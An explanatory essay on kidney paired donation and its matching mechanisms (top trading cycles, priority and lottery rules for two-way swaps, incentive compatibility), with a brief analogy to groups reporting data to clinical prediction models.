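# Kidney exchange as a model for allocating predictions and services among groups

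## What kidney exchange is and what its rules must achieve

Kidney exchange, which doctors usually call kidney paired donation, arranges transplants for patients who have a willing living donor but cannot accept that donor's kidney. In the simplest case, two such patients trade donors, so that each donor gives to the other's patient. Larger exchanges link three or more patients. Economists and computer scientists have worked on the rules for more than twenty years, largely because kidney exchange is a market without prices, in which nobody may pay for a kidney. A programme must persuade patients, hospitals and sometimes whole countries to join and to be honest about what they bring, and it can do so only through the way it allocates transplants.

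The United States has a large kidney shortage, with some 94,000 people waiting for a transplant at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Surgeons there carried out 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026). Only 6,521 of those kidneys came from living people, up from 6,419 the year before. There have been fewer than 7,000 living donors a year for about two decades, according to a US health department release reproduced in the economist Alvin Roth's *HHS Announces Winners of the 2026 Prize Challenge* (2026).

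Living donors matter more than their numbers suggest, since their kidneys last longer. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) shows that among recipients aged 65 or older, 79.8% of transplants from living donors had lasted five years, against 66.1% of those from deceased donors. Exchanges accounted for 23.4% of living-donor transplants in 2024, according to the same report, which works out at about 1,500. That is still short of the estimated potential for the United States given in *Market Design for Kidney Exchange* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2011), which was 2,000 additional transplants a year.

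### Why a willing donor may be unable to give

A donor has to pass two tests, the first of which is blood type. Blood carries the A protein, the B protein, both (type AB) or neither (type O), and a patient can normally accept a kidney only if it has no A or B protein that the patient lacks. So a type O donor can give to anyone, a type A donor to A and AB patients, a type B donor to B and AB patients, and a type AB donor only to AB patients. This means a type O patient can take only a type O kidney.

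The other test, the crossmatch, looks for antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's tissue. Such antibodies usually come from a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant. Sönmez and Ünver cite a chance of around 11% that a random patient has them against a random donor of suitable blood type, but the chance varies widely between patients. In the US registry data they used for simulations, about 70% of patients reacted against fewer than one donor in ten, while nearly 10% reacted against more than eight in ten. Doctors call the latter group highly sensitized. Ong and Kumar (2022) report in *Kidney Paired Exchange* that, counting both tests, one in three potential living donors is incompatible with the person they want to help.

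Before exchange existed, that was the end of the matter and the donor went home. A swap rescues the offer, with one complication. A donation is a gift, no contract can force a donor to go through with it, and a donor whose own patient already has a new kidney might back out. Programmes therefore began by operating on everyone in an exchange at the same time, which limits how many pairs one exchange can hold. By 2012 the national transplant network had loosened this a little. In OPTN's *Proposal to Establish Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) Policy*, the donor operations had to begin on the same day, once all the surgeons had agreed to proceed, because some exchanges ran between opposite coasts. (Chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own, escape part of the problem.)

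### The ban on payment

Kidney swaps caused legal trouble in the United States because a swap is a trade. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Organ Transplant Act* of 1984, anyone who knowingly acquires or transfers a human organ for "valuable consideration" faces a fine of up to $50,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Payments for medical costs and for a donor's travel, housing and lost wages do not count as valuable consideration. The usual worry about paid donation is that it exploits poor people, who would sell their organs to rich patients. According to Stanford Open Minds' *The market with no prices*, Roth argues that exchange does not raise this worry because every pair gives a kidney and gets one.

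For years it was unclear whether giving one kidney in return for another broke the ban on exchanging organs for "valuable consideration". The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that programmes had stayed confined to limited areas partly for fear of breaching the ban. The national network drew up a plan in 2004 and put it out for public comment twice, but could not approve it. U.S. Congress' *Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act* (2007) removed the doubt by exempting paired donation from the ban. The House had passed its bill by 422 votes to 0. The exemption applies only if each donor is incompatible with their own patient and compatible with another patient in the group, everyone enters a single agreement, and nothing else of value changes hands. Adding cash to even out an unequal trade is therefore still a crime.

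The transplant physician F. T. Rapaport had proposed the idea two decades earlier, in 1986. Doctors in South Korea carried out the first exchange in 1991 and a team in Basel did Europe's first in 1999, according to *Addressing Kidney Transplant Shortage*. The American surgeons Anthony Monaco and Paul Morrissey followed in 2000, with an exchange for two patients whose donors had the wrong blood type (Roth 2010, *The first kidney exchange in the U.S.*). In 2004 a surgeon, a tissue-typing expert and three economists (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver) set up the New England Program for Kidney Exchange, the first US clearinghouse to choose its exchanges by a formal matching rule. Sönmez and Ünver say the lack of such a rule was the initial hurdle for exchange. They may overstate this slightly because they designed the rule, and the legal doubt was plainly a hurdle too.

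### Drawing the pool as a graph

An invented pool of five pairs, each a patient and their willing donor, shows what a matching rule has to work with.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Patients the donor can give to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 2 |
| 2 | B | A | 1, 4 |
| 3 | O | A | 1, 4 |
| 4 | A | O | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | O | B | 2 |

Pair 4 looks out of place, since an O donor suits an A patient by blood type. This patient has antibodies against this particular donor. The compatibility graph has one point per pair and an arrow wherever one pair's donor can give to another pair's patient:

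```
 pair 5 ----> pair 2 <---> pair 1 <---- pair 3
   ^            ^            ^            ^
   |            |            |            |
   |            v            |            v
[==================  pair 4  ==================]
```

An exchange is a closed loop of arrows, or cycle. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and so can 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. There is also a three-way cycle in which donor 4 gives to patient 5, donor 5 to patient 2, and donor 2 to patient 4. Each donor can give only once, so the programme has to choose among these cycles. At most four transplants are possible, for instance by swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The five patients can't all receive a kidney, because patients 3 and 5 both need type O and the pool has only one O donor.

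### Why O donors are scarce and O patients are not

That bottleneck arises in general, because compatible couples don't need an exchange. Suppose there are 100 couples in which the patient has type O and the donor type A, and 100 more with the types reversed. All 100 O patients are incompatible with their donors, so all 100 couples join the pool. The A patients can take a kidney from their O donors unless they have a positive crossmatch, so only about 11 of them need an exchange. The other 89 donors give directly and never join the pool. The pool therefore has about nine O patients with A donors for every A patient with an O donor, even though the two kinds of couple were equally common to begin with.

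Sönmez and Ünver sort every possible pair along these lines, writing the patient's type before the donor's.

| Class | Patient–donor types | What keeps the donor from giving directly |
|---|---|---|
| Overdemanded | A–O, B–O, AB–O, AB–A, AB–B | Antibodies |
| Underdemanded | O–A, O–B, O–AB, A–AB, B–AB | Blood type |
| Self-demanded | O–O, A–A, B–B, AB–AB | Antibodies |
| Reciprocally demanded | A–B, B–A | Blood type |

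An overdemanded pair offers a more widely usable kidney than the one it needs. An underdemanded pair needs a more widely usable kidney than the one it offers, and it can make a two-way swap only with its mirror image (an O–A pair with an A–O pair) or with the very rare AB–O type. Underdemanded pairs therefore accumulate in a large pool, and the number of transplants depends heavily on how many overdemanded pairs join. Much of the difficulty in designing the rules arises because whoever controls an overdemanded pair has something that everybody else wants.

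Type O patients also do badly outside exchange. They make up 53.0% of adults on the US waiting list, and Lentine and colleagues found that type O patients received deceased-donor kidneys in 2024 at a rate of 19.4 per 100 patient-years of waiting, compared with 43.7 for type AB patients.

### Four definitions

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what participants report into an allocation. One example is to carry out as many transplants as possible and break ties in favour of whoever has waited longest. A mechanism can also use chance, such as a coin toss to choose between an arrangement that serves patient 3 and one that serves patient 5.

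An allocation is *Pareto-efficient* if no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Swapping only pairs 2 and 4 is not Pareto-efficient, because swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 still gives patients 2 and 4 kidneys and also helps patients 1 and 3. A Pareto-efficient allocation may not produce the most transplants. The three-way cycle through pairs 4, 5 and 2 is Pareto-efficient even though it yields three transplants where four are possible, because every arrangement with four leaves patient 5 without a kidney.

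A mechanism is *individually rational* if no participant ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. Taking donor 5's kidney for patient 2 and giving patient 5 nothing would break this condition. The condition is easy to meet for incompatible pairs, because the patient either gets a compatible kidney or keeps the donor for a later exchange.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible*, or *strategy-proof*, if a truthful and complete report is each participant's best choice, whatever the others report. Under such a mechanism, a patient whose husband and sister have both offered a kidney can never do better by registering only her husband. A rule that served patients with the fewest acceptable donors first would not be incentive compatible, because a patient could move up the order by reporting suitable kidneys as unacceptable.

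Designers care so much about this last condition because false reports deprive other people of transplants. Suppose the programme allows only two-way swaps, and patient 4 turns down donor 3 in the hope of something better. This removes an arrow from the graph, which rules out the swap between 3 and 4 and reduces the most transplants the programme can arrange from four to two.

### Who can stay out, and who can misreport

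The possible lies depend on who is reporting. A patient cannot pass off an incompatible donor as compatible, because a blood test would expose the lie. Sönmez and Ünver therefore worry that patients will refuse compatible kidneys or not list all their willing donors. Pairs can also stay out of the exchange. Those with a compatible donor normally do, because they don't need a swap, so the pool loses many O donors, who are in short supply.

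Hospitals register pairs in the pool, and a hospital that knows some of its own pairs could swap with each other can arrange those transplants in-house and register only the pairs left over. This is known as withholding. A hospital can also decline to join. The US pilot programme, which began running in October 2010, required each hospital to sign a contract. Some hospitals had difficulty getting approval to sign and chose to wait, according to OPTN, and in 2012 the pilot had only about 200 patients. Hospitals' interests also differ from those of a patient who wants one kidney, because hospitals want transplants for many people. A rule that gives every pair good reason to be honest may therefore still give a hospital good reason to withhold some of its pairs.

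Countries face a similar choice. Small ones such as Uruguay or Denmark have too few pairs to serve patients who are hard to match, so a donor abroad may be the only option for a highly sensitized patient there. Stanford Open Minds describes a recent exchange among three pairs, two in Israel and one in the United Arab Emirates. Governments still hesitate because of logistics and fear of organ trafficking, and domestic law can prevent exchange even within a country. India, for example, requires a living donor to be a relative or spouse of the patient. A country that joins an international exchange could still match its easy pairs at home and send only the difficult ones abroad, much as a hospital can.

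Patients face the same two questions, whether to take part and whether to report truthfully, when a clinic asks for their sex, age band or HIV status to use in a prediction model. Each group has reason to ask whether its predictions will be at least as accurate as those it would get by withholding the information, and whether it would get better ones by claiming to be another group. The settings differ in that donor 4 has only one kidney to give, whereas an accurate prediction for one group need not make another group's predictions less accurate. But the clinic, like the exchange programme, depends on information that people can withhold or falsify.

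## The first mechanism: trading cycles when patients rank kidneys

A compatibility graph shows which kidneys a patient can accept, but patients may also prefer some of those kidneys to others, since donors differ in age, for example, and in how closely their tissue matches the patient's. *Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2004) proposed the first formal mechanism for kidney exchange, designed for patients who rank the available kidneys.

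The first mechanism was based on top trading cycles, an algorithm that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to the mathematician David Gale. Shapley and Scarf imagined a market where everyone owns one house, ranks all the houses, and can trade but not pay. With patients as the owners and their donors' kidneys as the houses, the model fits kidney exchange almost unchanged, provided donors want whatever their patients want.

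### Top trading cycles on five pairs

In each round, every patient points to their favourite donor still in the pool. A patient who finds none of the others acceptable points to their own donor. These arrows run from patient to donor, the reverse of those in a compatibility graph. There is always at least one cycle, because the pool is finite and following the arrows must eventually lead back to a pair already visited. The programme carries out every cycle, removes those pairs and starts again with the rest.

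Suppose the patients in the invented five-pair pool rank their compatible donors as follows.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Acceptable donors, favourite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 4, 3, 2 |
| 2 | B | A | 4, 5, 1 |
| 3 | O | A | 4 |
| 4 | A | O | 3, 2 |
| 5 | O | B | 4 |

- **Round 1.** Patients 1, 2, 3 and 5 all point to donor 4, and patient 4 points to donor 3. Pairs 3 and 4 form a cycle, so they swap and leave.
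- **Round 2.** Patient 1 now points to donor 2, and patient 2 to donor 5. Patient 5 has no acceptable donor left and points to donor 5, which is a cycle of one. Pair 5 leaves without a transplant and can try again in the next run.
- **Round 3.** Patient 2 points to donor 1, and patient 1 still points to donor 2. They swap.

No pair can end up worse off than if it had stayed out, because a donor leaves the pool only when their own patient does, and the patient can always point to that donor. The result is also Pareto-efficient. Patients who leave in round 1 get their favourite kidney, and patients who leave in round 2 get their favourite among the rest, so giving anyone a better kidney means taking it from somebody who left earlier. No group of pairs could do better by trading only among themselves, which economists describe as being in the core.

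Patient 2 has the most obvious motive to lie, since she wanted donor 4 and got donor 1, her third choice. But donor 4 left because patients 3 and 4 pointed to each other's donors, and they would have done so whatever patient 2 reported. In general, any kidney assigned in a round before a patient's own goes through a cycle that does not include her, so she could not have gotten it by reporting a different ranking.

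A lie might still get her into a cycle sooner, winning her a kidney in round 2 when the truth would have kept her in the pool until round 4. But the other patients in that cycle were already pointing along a path that leads to her, and they will keep doing so while she stays in the pool, because the kidneys they want are still there. She can therefore rank the kidneys truthfully and wait for a better one, then take the same kidney later if she can't get one. Roth proved in 1982 that truthful reporting is always a best choice in the housing model, and the proof carries over.

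The guarantee covers the ranking a patient submits in a single run. Roth and his co-authors point out that patients may still have strategic choices elsewhere in the transplant system, such as registering at several centres.

However, respecting rankings can reduce the number of transplants. Suppose patient 4 prefers donor 2 to donor 3 and nothing else changes. Pairs 2 and 4 then swap in round 1, and patients 1, 3 and 5 get no transplant, although four transplants are still possible. The outcome is Pareto-efficient because patients 2 and 4 both have their favourite kidney and would be worse off with any other. Whether to favour two first choices over two extra transplants depends on how much better the preferred kidneys are, and the surgeons later disagreed with the model on this point.

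### Trading a kidney for priority on the waiting list

Patient 5 leaves the pool without a kidney. Some hospitals already offered such patients a different trade, in which the donor gives a kidney to someone on the deceased-donor waiting list and the patient gets high priority for the next compatible kidney from a deceased donor. These list exchanges were at first more common than paired exchanges in New England, where hospitals carried out 17 list exchanges and four paired exchanges from 2001 through 2003.

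Roth and colleagues noticed that the idea resembled a solution to a problem in campus housing. A student who already has a room may refuse to enter a room draw for fear of getting a worse one. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez had shown in 1999 how to remove that fear. If somebody asks for an occupied room, its tenant moves to the front of the queue and chooses first. A list exchange likewise moves a patient to the front of the queue for deceased donors' kidneys when somebody else takes their donor's kidney. But while a housing office knows which rooms are empty, nobody knows which deceased donors' kidneys will arrive, or when. The patient must therefore decide how an uncertain kidney from the queue ranks among the living donors' kidneys.

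The extended mechanism, top trading cycles and chains, lets patients point to the waiting list as well as to donors. Whenever there are cycles, it carries them out as before. If there are none, then following the arrows from any pair must lead to the list, since the path cannot loop. The economists call such a path a w-chain, with w for the waiting list. (It differs from the chains that unattached donors start, because every donor in a w-chain has a patient.)

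In the five-pair pool, suppose patient 5 would accept priority on the waiting list if donor 4 is gone. Round 1 is unchanged. In round 2, patient 1 points to donor 2, patient 2 to donor 5, and patient 5 to the list. Donor 2 gives to patient 1, donor 5 gives to patient 2, and patient 5 gets priority on the list. Donor 1, whose kidney nobody in the chain has claimed, gives to someone on the list. Patient 2 gets her second choice instead of her third.

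### Which chain to choose

Several w-chains can exist at once and overlap. For instance, pair 5 forms one chain by itself and another with pair 2. The programme therefore needs a rule for choosing among them. It must also decide whether the spare kidney at the chain's end goes to the list immediately or stays on offer to the remaining pairs until the procedure finishes. Roth and colleagues compared six rules.

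| Chain chosen | Spare kidney | Pareto-efficient? | Strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Goes to the list at once | No | Yes |
| Longest | Goes to the list at once | No | No |
| Longest | Stays on offer | Yes | No |
| The one starting from the highest-priority pair | Goes to the list at once | No | Yes |
| The one starting from the highest-priority pair | Stays on offer | Yes | Yes |
| As above, with pairs that have type O donors first in priority | Goes at once if type O, otherwise stays on offer | No | Yes |

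American hospitals were using the shortest chains, each with a single pair. In the example, that would send donor 5's kidney straight to the list and leave patients 1 and 2 to swap. Patient 2 would be back to her third choice, and no other pair would gain anything. Keeping the spare kidney on offer avoids this waste. (Efficiency here counts only the pairs in the exchange, so it says nothing about what happens to people on the waiting list.)

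Choosing the longest chain rewards lying because a patient's own ranking affects how long a chain is. In the paper's example with twelve pairs, two chains of three pairs tie for longest, and a patient in the chain that loses the tie-break ends up with a fourth-choice kidney. If that patient falsely ranks the third choice above the second, the patient joins the other chain and gets the third-choice kidney, because that chain is now four pairs long and certain to be selected.

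A priority list removes this temptation. The programme starts from the highest-priority pair and follows the arrows, and a patient's ranking does not affect whether that path reaches them. If the path reaches them, they get their favourite among the kidneys still available. The economists simulated the version that keeps the spare kidney on offer, which is both efficient and strategy-proof. The last rule in the table gives up some efficiency to send more type O kidneys to the waiting list.

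### The simulations

Roth and colleagues generated 100 random pools each of 30, 100 and 300 couples, using blood types and ages from US transplant data on white patients. The simulated donors were not blood relatives of their patients. Patients preferred younger donors and those who shared more of the six proteins that determine tissue type. Since no data existed on how many patients would trade their donor's kidney for priority on the waiting list, the economists tried two assumptions: that none of the patients with incompatible donors would, or that 40% would. The table gives the average share of patients who received a living donor's kidney, and its row for cycles and chains uses the 40% assumption.

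| | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 54.8% | 54.8% | 53.9% |
| Two-way swaps | 68.5% | 73.6% | 75.0% |
| Top trading cycles | 82.5% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Top trading cycles and chains | 84.7% | 89.4% | 92.3% |
| Pairs in the largest cycle, on average | 5.7 | 10.1 | 16.8 |

Kidneys also matched better. In pools of 100, the average number of mismatched proteins fell from 4.8 without exchange to 3.7 with trading cycles.

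These gains rely heavily on couples who didn't need an exchange. About 55 of every 100 simulated patients could take their own donor's kidney, yet under top trading cycles only about 12 did. The others traded for a better kidney, which brought many scarce O donors into the pool. In a more cautious simulation, patients with a compatible donor traded only for a clearly better kidney. The share of patients transplanted hardly changed (87.2% in pools of 100), but more than half of the compatible couples still traded.

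In *A Kidney Exchange Clearinghouse in New England* (2005), Roth, Sönmez and Ünver used simulations to separate the effect of these couples from the effect of long cycles. They again took pools of 100 couples, but this time patients regarded all compatible kidneys as equal. When the simulations left out compatible couples but allowed cycles of any length, about 76 patients received a living donor's kidney. When they included compatible couples but allowed only two-way swaps, about 91 did. So getting compatible couples to join mattered much more than allowing long cycles. The economists called the figures with compatible couples an upper bound, since an exchange would not be desirable for many of those couples.

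### What list trades do to type O patients

Doctors worried that list exchanges would hurt type O patients without a donor. Few O donors are incompatible with their patients, so the couples who turn to the list mostly have an O patient and a donor of another type. For example, the list receives donor 1's type B kidney, and patient 5 takes a type O kidney ahead of people who have been waiting for one.

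Roth and colleagues argued that these patients would gain overall, because fewer type O patients with donors would need the list. For every 100 couples in the simulations, 21.9 type O patients joined the list when only two-way swaps were available. With top trading cycles and chains, 5.7 joined in the ordinary way and another 3.5, after subtracting the type O kidneys that living donors gave to the list, went to the head of the queue.

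The argument is right about the mechanism as a whole, but the benefit comes from the cycles. Trading cycles alone left 9.3 type O patients on the list, all in the ordinary queue. Adding list trades left 9.2, with 3.5 of them at the front. So the list trades barely reduced the demand for type O kidneys, and they put some O patients with donors ahead of those without. Roth and colleagues also conceded that the benefit is clearest for people who join the list once exchange is established. Someone who has already waited three years gains less from a drop in newcomers and still has to wait longer when others get priority.

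### Why surgeons did not adopt it

The economists took the mechanism to transplant surgeons in New England, who objected to most of its features. The most obvious difficulty was cycle length. Each pair needs two operations, and all the operations in a cycle had to be simultaneous, so a two-way swap takes four surgical teams, and the largest cycle in the simulations, with 26 pairs, would have taken 52. The surgeons thought they could manage only two-way swaps, at least initially.

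They also preferred to leave out list exchanges and compatible couples. Surgeons were reluctant to tell a couple with a workable transplant to give it up for a trade, even though the trade can benefit both couples. In an example from the 2005 paper, a 25-year-old patient has a compatible 50-year-old donor, and a 50-year-old patient has an incompatible 25-year-old donor. If they swapped donors, the younger patient would get a younger kidney, and the older patient would get a transplant.

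The most basic disagreement was about the rankings themselves. The surgeons thought that, to a first approximation, a patient should be indifferent between compatible kidneys from living donors. According to Sönmez and Ünver, a 2000 study by Gjertson and Cecka found that all such kidneys were equally likely to survive, while Opelz, using European data, had found in 1997 that tissue matching does matter. Nobody disputed that the donor's age and health make a difference.

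If the surgeons were right, top trading cycles could give up transplants for very little benefit. In the variant where patient 4 prefers donor 2, the mechanism leaves patients 1 and 3 without kidneys so that patients 2 and 4 can have kidneys that are hardly better than the alternatives. The economists accepted the surgeons' view as a working assumption. They designed their next mechanisms for two-way swaps among incompatible pairs and treated each kidney as either acceptable or not.

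## Two-way exchange when a kidney is either acceptable or not

*Pairwise kidney exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005) works out what a programme can achieve with only two-way swaps when patients see each kidney as either acceptable or not. Economists call such preferences dichotomous. *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences* (2025) also assumes them, in daycare assignment.

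Limiting exchanges to two pairs means fewer transplants. In a database of patients with incompatible donors at Massachusetts General Hospital, 18% could get a kidney through two-way swaps, compared with 27% if larger exchanges were possible. With only two-way swaps, however, a programme can rank patients in any order without reducing the number of transplants those swaps allow, and patients have no reason to misreport.

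### From arrows to lines

With only two-way swaps, an arrow in one direction is useless. What matters is whether two pairs can each give to the other, so the economists replaced the compatibility graph with a simpler one that has a line between two pairs wherever arrows run both ways. The five-pair pool then looks like this:

```
pair 1 ---- pair 2 ---- pair 4 ---- pair 3          pair 5
```

Pair 5 no longer has any connections, because donor 4 can give to patient 5 but donor 5 cannot give to patient 4. Each line represents a swap, and a matching is a set of lines in which no pair appears twice.

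With yes-or-no preferences, a matching is Pareto-efficient if no other matching serves all the same patients and at least one more. When larger exchanges are allowed, such a matching can produce fewer transplants than the maximum possible, as the three-way cycle in this pool does. If only two-way swaps are allowed, every Pareto-efficient matching produces the maximum number.

To see why, suppose a proposed matching has fewer swaps than a maximum matching, and draw the swaps of both as lines between pairs. Each pair is in at most one swap from each matching, so the lines form separate paths and loops along which the two matchings alternate. The maximum matching has more swaps, so at least one path begins and ends with swaps from the maximum matching. The pairs at the two ends of that path have no partner in the proposed matching. Replacing the proposed swaps on the path with the maximum matching's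 swaps gives those two pairs partners, and everyone else on the path still has one. So the proposed matching was not Pareto-efficient. In the five-pair pool, this step turns a single swap between 2 and 4 into two swaps, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

Repeating the step proves something more useful. If some matching serves a given set of patients, then some maximum matching serves all of those patients and perhaps others. They may have to change partners, but none of them loses her transplant. Mathematicians call a family of sets with this kind of structure a matroid. One consequence is that giving a patient priority never reduces the number of transplants, and it displaces at most one other patient. (The same property affects what hospitals can gain by withholding pairs.)

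### The priority mechanism

Organ banks already used priority lists to allocate deceased donors' kidneys, so Roth and colleagues looked for an exchange rule that could use one too. The programme first ranks the patients, perhaps with highly sensitized patients at the top because they rarely get an offer. It then goes down the list and keeps each patient if some matching can serve her and everyone already kept.

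Another invented pool has six pairs, labelled P to U in order of priority. Patients P, R, S and T have antibodies against their own donors but not against anyone else's.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Can swap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | A | R, S, T |
| Q | O | A | T |
| R | A | A | P, S, T |
| S | A | A | P, R, T |
| T | A | O | P, Q, R, S, U |
| U | O | A | T |

1. Patient P has three possible partners, so the programme keeps P.
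2. Patient Q can swap only with T. P can make do with R or S, so the programme keeps Q as well.
3. Patient R fits in if P swaps with R and Q swaps with T.
4. Patient S does not fit. Q needs T, which leaves P, R and S to swap among themselves, and one of the three must be left over. The programme skips S.
5. Patient T is already Q's partner, so the programme keeps T.
6. Patient U can swap only with T, whom Q needs. The programme skips U.

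The programme chooses partners only at the end. If it had matched P with T at the first step, Q would have lost her only chance of a swap.

Four patients get a kidney, which is the most this pool allows. If the programme moved S to the top of the list, S would get a kidney instead of R, and the total would still be four. A programme could also give patients points instead of ranks. Serving them in order of points then produces the highest possible total of points, however large the gaps between patients' points. Transplant centres that disagree about who deserves priority can therefore use the same mechanism with different lists. The ranking matters less for some patients, such as T, who is fifth on the list but gets a kidney under any ranking because T's type O donor is so useful to the others.

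The New England programme began using a version of this mechanism in 2004 and later extended it to exchanges of up to four pairs, according to Sönmez and Ünver. Other countries still rely on two-way swaps, including France, Italy, Sweden and India, according to *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences* (Tsukamoto, 2026).

### Why hiding a donor or refusing a kidney does not help

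Patients P, Q, R and T cannot improve on their result, since each wants a transplant and gets one. Patient S is left out, so she has more reason to try to manipulate the result. She might, for instance, refuse R's donor in the hope of changing the arrangement.

Refusing a kidney won't help S get a match. When the programme reaches her, it has kept P, Q and R, and no matching serves all four patients. Every matching that serves P, Q and R therefore leaves S without a partner, so it remains available whatever she refuses. The programme will still reach her with the same three patients kept. Refusing a kidney can only remove possible swaps, so there will still be no matching that serves her as well.

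Hiding a donor removes possible swaps in the same way. Suppose S has a sister with type O blood who is also willing to donate but is incompatible with S because of antibodies. If S registers her sister, S can swap with Q or U as well as with P, R and T. The programme can then swap P with R, Q with T and S with U, so all six patients get a kidney. If S doesn't register her sister, neither S nor U gets a kidney.

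The argument requires that nothing a patient reports can change her place on the list, and that she cannot accept a kidney in advance and back out later without a heavy penalty. The theorem shows only that the mechanism adds no new reason to conceal a donor or refuse a kidney. Roth and colleagues point out that a family might still register only the father at first because they want a sister to donate only if nobody can use his kidney, and that a donor might be unwilling to give to certain patients.

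Sönmez and Ünver report a 2005 theorem by Hatfield which implies that priority rules remain strategy-proof when a programme allows larger exchanges, whatever the size limit, as long as preferences are yes-or-no. But following priorities may then reduce the total number of transplants. If the top patient can take part only in a two-way swap, for example, serving her may block a three-way exchange.

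### A lottery instead of a list

The priority mechanism leaves out S and U every time it runs on this pool. A programme with no good reason to rank P above S could draw lots instead. Roth and colleagues designed a lottery, the egalitarian mechanism, that makes patients' chances of a transplant as equal as compatibility allows.

To find out how far that is, they used a theorem from the 1960s, the Gallai–Edmonds decomposition, which sorts patients into three classes:

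- Underdemanded patients are those whom at least one maximum matching leaves out.
- Overdemanded patients get a kidney in every maximum matching and can swap with at least one underdemanded patient.
- Perfectly matched patients are the rest. They always get a kidney, and they get it by swapping among themselves.

These classes depend on the whole pool, so they differ from the blood-type classes with similar names. Here T is overdemanded and the other five patients are underdemanded, including P, R and S, whose A–A pairs are self-demanded in the blood-type classification.

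Without T, the underdemanded patients fall into three separate clusters: P, R and S together, Q alone, and U alone. By the theorem, every such cluster has an odd number of patients, and whichever one is left out, the others can all swap among themselves. All of a cluster's patients can be matched only if one of them swaps with an overdemanded patient. T can swap with a patient from only one of the three clusters, so every maximum matching leaves out two patients.

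The lottery determines how T is shared. If a collection of g clusters contains n patients, and h overdemanded patients can swap with them, then at least g − h of the n patients must miss out, so the worst-off patient's chance is at most (n − (g − h)) / n. This limit is (2 − (2 − 1)) / 2, or one half, for Q and U together, and (5 − (3 − 1)) / 5, or three fifths, for all three clusters. The mechanism finds the collection with the lowest limit, gives everyone in it exactly that chance, sets aside the overdemanded patients they need, and repeats this for the remaining clusters.

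A coin toss decides whether Q or U swaps with T, so each has a 50% chance of a transplant. P, R and S draw lots to decide which two of them swap, so each has a 67% chance without T. Sometimes letting T swap with one of those three would improve their chances but reduce those of Q and U, who are already worse off.

In a more complicated example from the paper, a lone patient and two clusters of three patients compete to swap with one overdemanded patient. The lone patient gets the swap with probability 5/7 and each cluster gets it with probability 1/7, so all seven patients have the same 5/7 chance of a transplant.

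No other lottery gives the worst-off patient a better chance, or the two worst-off patients a higher combined chance, and so on up the list. Equalizing chances this way does not reduce the number of transplants, because the lottery chooses only among matchings of maximum size. Roth and colleagues also proved that each patient still does best by reporting truthfully.

Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, show how much of this depends on two-way swaps. When all possible matchings have the same size, the usual measures of fairness lead to the same lottery. With three-way exchanges, they can lead to different ones. Suppose one pair can take part either in a two-way swap or in a three-way exchange with two other pairs. Always choosing the three-way exchange gives three transplants but leaves one patient with no chance. Flipping a fair coin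 gives everyone at least a 50% chance but lowers the average to 2.5 transplants. Maximizing the product of the patients' chances, a common compromise, means choosing the three-way exchange two thirds of the time.

Chang and colleagues proved that a programme with two-way and three-way exchanges can include any patient who belongs to some exchange while losing at most three transplants.

### When patients care which kidney they get

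European doctors were less willing than the New England surgeons to treat compatible kidneys as equal. Nicoló and Rodríguez Álvarez (2009), in *Feasibility Constraints and Protective Behavior in Efficient Kidney Exchange*, studied what happens if patients prefer some acceptable kidneys to others. They assumed that the programme knows each patient's ranking of kidneys from medical tests and has to ask only how good a kidney must be for the patient to accept it rather than stay on dialysis and wait.

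Even this much private information is enough to cause trouble. Consider three patients whose preferences run in a circle.

| Patient | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y's donor | Z's donor |
| Y | Z's donor | X's donor |
| Z | X's donor | Y's donor |

If each of the three patients would accept either of the other two kidneys, an efficient programme carries out one swap. The three positions in the circle are symmetric, so suppose X and Y swap. X gets her first choice, Y gets her second, and Z gets nothing.

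Now suppose X would accept only her first choice. The programme must still swap X with Y, because otherwise X could get the kidney she wants by pretending to accept both. Next, suppose Y would also accept only her first choice, the kidney from Z's donor. Then the only possible swap is between Y and Z. If the programme carries it out, Y could have got her first choice in the previous case by pretending to accept nothing else. If it doesn't, it wastes two transplants. So no rule for two-way exchange can be efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof at once.

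Top trading cycles avoids the problem by giving all three patients their first choice in one three-way cycle. But Nicoló and Rodríguez Álvarez proved that the impossibility returns under any cap on cycle length smaller than the number of patients in the pool. The impossibility arises even if patients only sort acceptable kidneys into two grades.

Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, reach a similar result without requiring efficiency. They require only that patients get certain kidneys they could obviously secure by themselves or with one partner. For example, a patient who doesn't get her first choice should get her second if that donor's patient ranks her donor first. Only top trading cycles satisfies three weak conditions like this together with strategy-proofness, and it can need a cycle as large as the whole pool. Under two-way exchange, the condition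 in the example can't be met in a circle like the one above, even without the other conditions. If X and Y swap, Y would rather have swapped with Z, and Z would have agreed.

Y's bluff is risky, however. If Z does not want Y's donor, Y gets no kidney, although an honest report would have gotten her one. *Transplant Quality and Patients' Preferences in Paired Kidney Exchange* (2012), the two economists' later article, shows that honesty is the only sensible strategy for patients who care first about avoiding the worst outcome, provided the programme uses two-way swaps and maximizes exchanges. Their 2009 paper shows that this result can fail once three-way exchanges are possible. A programme that stays with two-way swaps may therefore get honest reports even from choosy patients, but this depends on their caution, since a bluff can sometimes succeed.

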